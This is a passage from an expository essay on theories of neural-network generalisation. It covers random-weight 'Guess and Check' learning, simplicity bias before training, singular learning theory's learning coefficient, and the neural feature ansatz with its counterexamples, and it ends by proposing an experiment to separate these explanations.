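Here w and d are the teacher's width and depth, W and D are those of the larger network, and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. The larger network has about W²D parameters, so the bound again grows much more slowly than the parameter count. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound can be of order W × ε. For a network 1,000 neurons wide, such a bound is useless unless fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong.

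One of Madhow and Wang's examples concerns target functions with a small Barron norm, a version of the variation norm. When the number of inputs is fixed and the depth suits the target, random networks that fit the data learn these functions at the best known rate, up to logarithmic factors. This bears directly on the L1 account because it shows that a learner can benefit from a target's small norm without minimising that norm.

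These theorems don't require gradient descent, but they still rely on a kind of sparsity. They guarantee good predictions when a few neurons can represent the target, because unused neurons leave other weights free to vary. They offer an alternative to the claim that training creates the bias, but are compatible with the claim that a preference for few effective neurons helps generalisation.

### Wide matrix factorisations need gradient descent

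In matrix factorisation, researchers can compare the two explanations exactly. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, study recovering a low-rank matrix from a few measurements. They prove that as the width grows, Guess and Check becomes no better than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the data.

Each entry of a product of two wide random matrices is a sum of many random terms, so the entries approach independent Gaussian numbers as the width grows. In that limit, knowing that some entries match the data provides no information about the others. Gradient descent from small weights does link the entries, because it builds up the matrix from a few directions that affect all of them.

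In experiments, the researchers tried to recover a 5 × 5 matrix of rank 1 from 15 measurements, using two layers of weights. Gradient descent recovered it well at every width, both without a nonlinearity and with the smooth function tanh, but the error of Guess and Check rose with width until it reached chance level.

Depth had the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices stretches vectors mostly along one direction, so it is close to rank 1 before any training. Alexander and colleagues prove that, with a rank-1 target and linear layers, Guess and Check approaches perfect recovery as the number of layers grows. The architecture then provides the low-rank bias that gradient descent provides in a wide, shallow model.

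This is better evidence for a bias of gradient descent than the image experiments, because the target and the model are fully known. However, the theorem on width assumes a fixed tolerance for how closely the model must fit the data, so it does not exclude better results if the tolerance shrinks as the model widens. The sparsity is also in the rank, and a low-rank solution need not minimise the nuclear norm.

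### A preference for simple functions before training

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks are biased towards simple functions before training. Its main example uses functions with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and one output, also 0 or 1. There are 128 possible input combinations, so a list of 128 outputs specifies each function, and there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

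Mingard and colleagues measure simplicity with Lempel-Ziv complexity, an idea used in common file-compression methods. It scans the list of outputs and counts the new patterns that appear. Complexity is very low for a list of zeros, low for a repeating pattern, and high for a random list. They use this measure in place of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the list, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

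If K is a function's complexity, the probability that random weights compute it falls roughly like 2^(−aK), where a depends on the network. The number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. Together, all the functions of complexity K therefore have a probability proportional to

2^((1 − a)K)

If a = 1, the two effects cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. Moderately weakening the preference for simple functions is enough to make complicated ones dominate. If a = 0.8, functions of complexity 100 are together about 1,000 times as likely as functions of complexity 50.

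To vary this preference, the researchers used networks with ten layers and tanh neurons, and changed the spread of the random weights. With a spread of 1, all levels of complexity were about equally likely. With a spread of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as an average function, but there were so many complicated functions that a random network usually computed one of them. After training on 64 of the 128 inputs, the networks with the smaller spread predicted the other 64 much better when the target was simple. Neither kind did well on very complicated targets. A learner that chose at random among all the functions that fitted the 64 examples did no better than chance.

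The spread of the random weights is also the initialisation scale, so the result might come from a change in training instead. To address this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of trained networks without using gradient descent. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity before training by an estimate of how likely functions at that level are to fit the training examples. The prediction was close to the actual distribution of complexities of the trained networks. They could not calculate this prediction for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but networks with larger initial weights again started with more complicated functions and generalised worse.

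ReLU networks allow a cleaner test because their bias towards simple functions hardly changes with the spread of the weights. This bias exists before training, so it can't explain why gradient descent improved by almost 13 points in Peleg and Hein's experiment when only the initial weights changed.

Mingard and colleagues distinguish why networks generalise at all from why some generalise better than others, and answer only the first question. They also find the preference in kernels derived from infinitely wide networks, so it requires neither feature learning nor an L1 bias. But they expect feature learning to be an important reason why networks outperform other methods on large data sets.

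In at least one model, simpler functions need smaller weight norms. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) studies networks with discrete weights that correspond to logical formulas of a standard form, such as "(A and B) or (not C and D)". The length of the shortest formula for a function determines the smallest weight norm that can represent it. Random weights are exponentially more likely to produce functions with short formulas, and weight decay strengthens this bias and improves generalisation significantly. However, a function that is simple by another measure may still need a large norm. For example, the parity of seven inputs has a short description in words but needs 64 clauses in such a formula.

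### Degenerate parameters

Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded, offers a general account of why some functions fill more of the parameter space than others. It concerns degenerate parameters, which can change in some directions with unusually little effect on the function. The volume of parameter settings whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, like

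ε^λ

as ε goes to zero. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. A model with P parameters, none of them redundant, has λ = P/2. Degenerate parameters make λ smaller.

Suppose a neuron has 100 input weights and one output weight. If the target needs this neuron, the product of the output weight with each input weight has to be right, which fixes 100 numbers and gives λ = 50. If the target does not need the neuron, the output weight only has to be close to zero, and the input weights can take any values. Then λ = 1/2, so the unused neuron counts as one parameter instead of 100. Buzaglo and colleagues' counting argument also relies on the input weights of unused neurons being free.

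With n examples, a Bayesian learner favours the region of parameter space with the smallest value of

n × (average loss) + λ ln n

For 10,000 examples, using the extra neuron adds about 456 to the second term. The learner therefore favours solutions that leave the neuron unused, unless using it lowers the average loss by more than 0.046. This bias towards few neurons comes from volume, without any penalty on the weights.

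Joar Skalse objected in the 2023 essay *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. It describes which functions a parameterisation favours, but not why those functions predict well on real tasks. One could design a model whose most degenerate parameters compute erratic functions, and the formula would still hold. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same kind of objection to simplicity, and it applies equally to a small L1 norm.

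A defender of the theory can reply that the learning coefficient λ depends on the target as well as the model, so the theory does specify when learning is easy. We still don't know why λ is small for real targets in ordinary networks. The theory also differs from practice, because its formula describes Bayesian learners with very many examples, while overparameterised networks learn by gradient descent from comparatively few.

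### Reweighting the directions of the input

Features can also change without any explicit L1 penalty if a model learns which input directions matter. The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, measures this. For a function f with training inputs x₁, …, xₙ, it is the matrix

A = (1/n) × sum over i of [ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ ]

The gradients are with respect to the inputs, not the weights. For any unit vector z, zᵀAz is the average squared slope of f along z. A large value means moving the input along z changes the prediction a lot.

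*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, proposes that trained networks follow a rule called the neural feature ansatz. (A later version appeared in *Science* in 2024.) If W is the matrix of first-layer weights, the rule is that WᵀW is proportional to a power of A. The first layer then amplifies the directions to which the prediction is most sensitive. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also built this rule into a kernel method, the recursive feature machine:

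1. Fit a kernel method that treats all input directions equally.
2. Calculate the AGOP of the fitted function.
3. Change the kernel so that differences between inputs count more along directions with steep slopes and less along the others.
4. Fit the kernel method again, and repeat.

The recursive feature machine has no neurons, and each fit selects the solution with the smallest L2-type norm for the current kernel, but it can still learn features. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), by Mallinar and colleagues, shows that it can grok modular addition. The machine fits the training pairs exactly in every round, but predicts unseen pairs correctly only after several rounds of reweighting. A model can therefore learn useful features on this task without training products of weights by gradient descent.

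Repeated reweighting can nevertheless create an L1 bias of its own. Take a linear model and the earlier training example with inputs (2, 1) and correct answer 2. Suppose that each round minimises

β₁²/m₁ + β₂²/m₂

among the solutions that fit, where m₁ and m₂ are the sizes of the coefficients from the previous round. For a linear model, these are the square roots of the diagonal entries of the AGOP. Starting with m₁ = m₂ = 1, the rounds give:

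| Round | β₁ | β₂ | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 1.03 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every round uses an L2-type penalty, but the sequence approaches the L1 solution because, once the coefficients settle, dividing β² by |β| leaves |β|, which is an L1 penalty. Statisticians use this method, called iteratively reweighted least squares, to find sparse solutions.

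The result is different if the machine uses the whole AGOP matrix instead of its diagonal. After the first round, the slope is non-zero only along the direction (0.8, 0.4), so the second round returns the same solution and the machine stays at the one with the smallest L2 norm. Diagonal and fully connected linear networks differ in the same way. Whether reweighting is a true alternative to the L1 account therefore depends on whether it adjusts each input separately or learns directions jointly.

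### Counterexamples to the neural feature ansatz

The ansatz holds exactly in some linear networks. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that WᵀW equals A to the power 1/L in L-layer linear networks if training follows gradient flow and adjacent layers start in balance. If the layers start out of balance, training with weight decay removes the imbalance, so the relation holds in the long run.

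For nonlinear networks, Tansley and colleagues give a simple counterexample. The target is max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), and the inputs are equally likely to lie in each quarter of the plane. A network with two ReLU neurons, one for each input, computes the target exactly. The two matrices are:

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| WᵀW | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| AGOP | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.5 |

The off-diagonal entries of the AGOP are positive because both neurons are active at once on a quarter of the inputs. No positive power of the AGOP is proportional to WᵀW, so the ansatz fails even though the network predicts perfectly. Apart from rescaling, no other network with two such neurons computes this target.

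Adding a third neuron with input weights (1, 1) and an output weight of zero makes the ansatz hold exactly without changing the predictions. Weight decay would shrink the third neuron's weights to zero and break the ansatz again. In this example, the network with the smallest norm therefore violates the ansatz.

The AGOP also need not show how well a network predicts. Adding a constant to a perfect network leaves all its slopes the same but makes every prediction wrong. In the other direction, Tansley and colleagues consider the target

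x₂ + cos(n²x₁)/n

For n = 100, the function x₂ is within 0.01 of the target everywhere. But the target oscillates so fast that its average squared slope is about 5,000 along x₁, compared with 1 along x₂. The approximation has zero slope along x₁.

These examples refute the ansatz as a general law, but not as an approximation for typical networks. *Emergence in non-neural models* notes that the two matrices are usually very similar after training, but not exactly proportional, and that how similar they are depends on the architecture, initialisation, data and training procedure. In experiments by Tansley and colleagues, ReLU networks learned targets that depend on five directions in a 20-dimensional input space, and the first-layer weights concentrated on about five directions. The researchers trained the networks with weight decay, so the experiments don't show whether gradient descent alone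 would have this effect.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Guess and Check and gradient descent differ in more than sparsity, so comparing them is not enough to test the L1 account. A better experiment would add a training method that learns features but ends with dense weights. The mirror-descent variants that produced such weights in earlier experiments are candidates. All the networks would have the same architecture and fit the same training data, and a recursive feature machine would also learn from that data.

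If a few neurons are enough to represent the target, the explanations predict different results:

| Main source of generalisation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Architecture or a preference for simple functions before training | Random, sparse and dense networks have similar test errors |
| Learning which input directions matter | Sparse networks, dense networks and the recursive feature machine do about equally well, and random networks do worse |
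| An L1-like bias over neurons | Sparse networks do best, and test error rises with the variation norm |

The experiment should also include targets that need many neurons. If the sparse networks kept their full advantage on those targets, something other than sparsity would explain it. The researchers would have to measure the variation norm and the AGOP directly, since a different optimiser might change both.

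Guess and Check restricts such an experiment to a few dozen examples, where networks may behave differently from those that learn from millions. For larger training sets, researchers would need approximate methods of sampling weights that fit the data. Many of these methods follow the gradient of the loss, so they could introduce some of the optimiser's bias into the random networks, which are supposed to be free of it.
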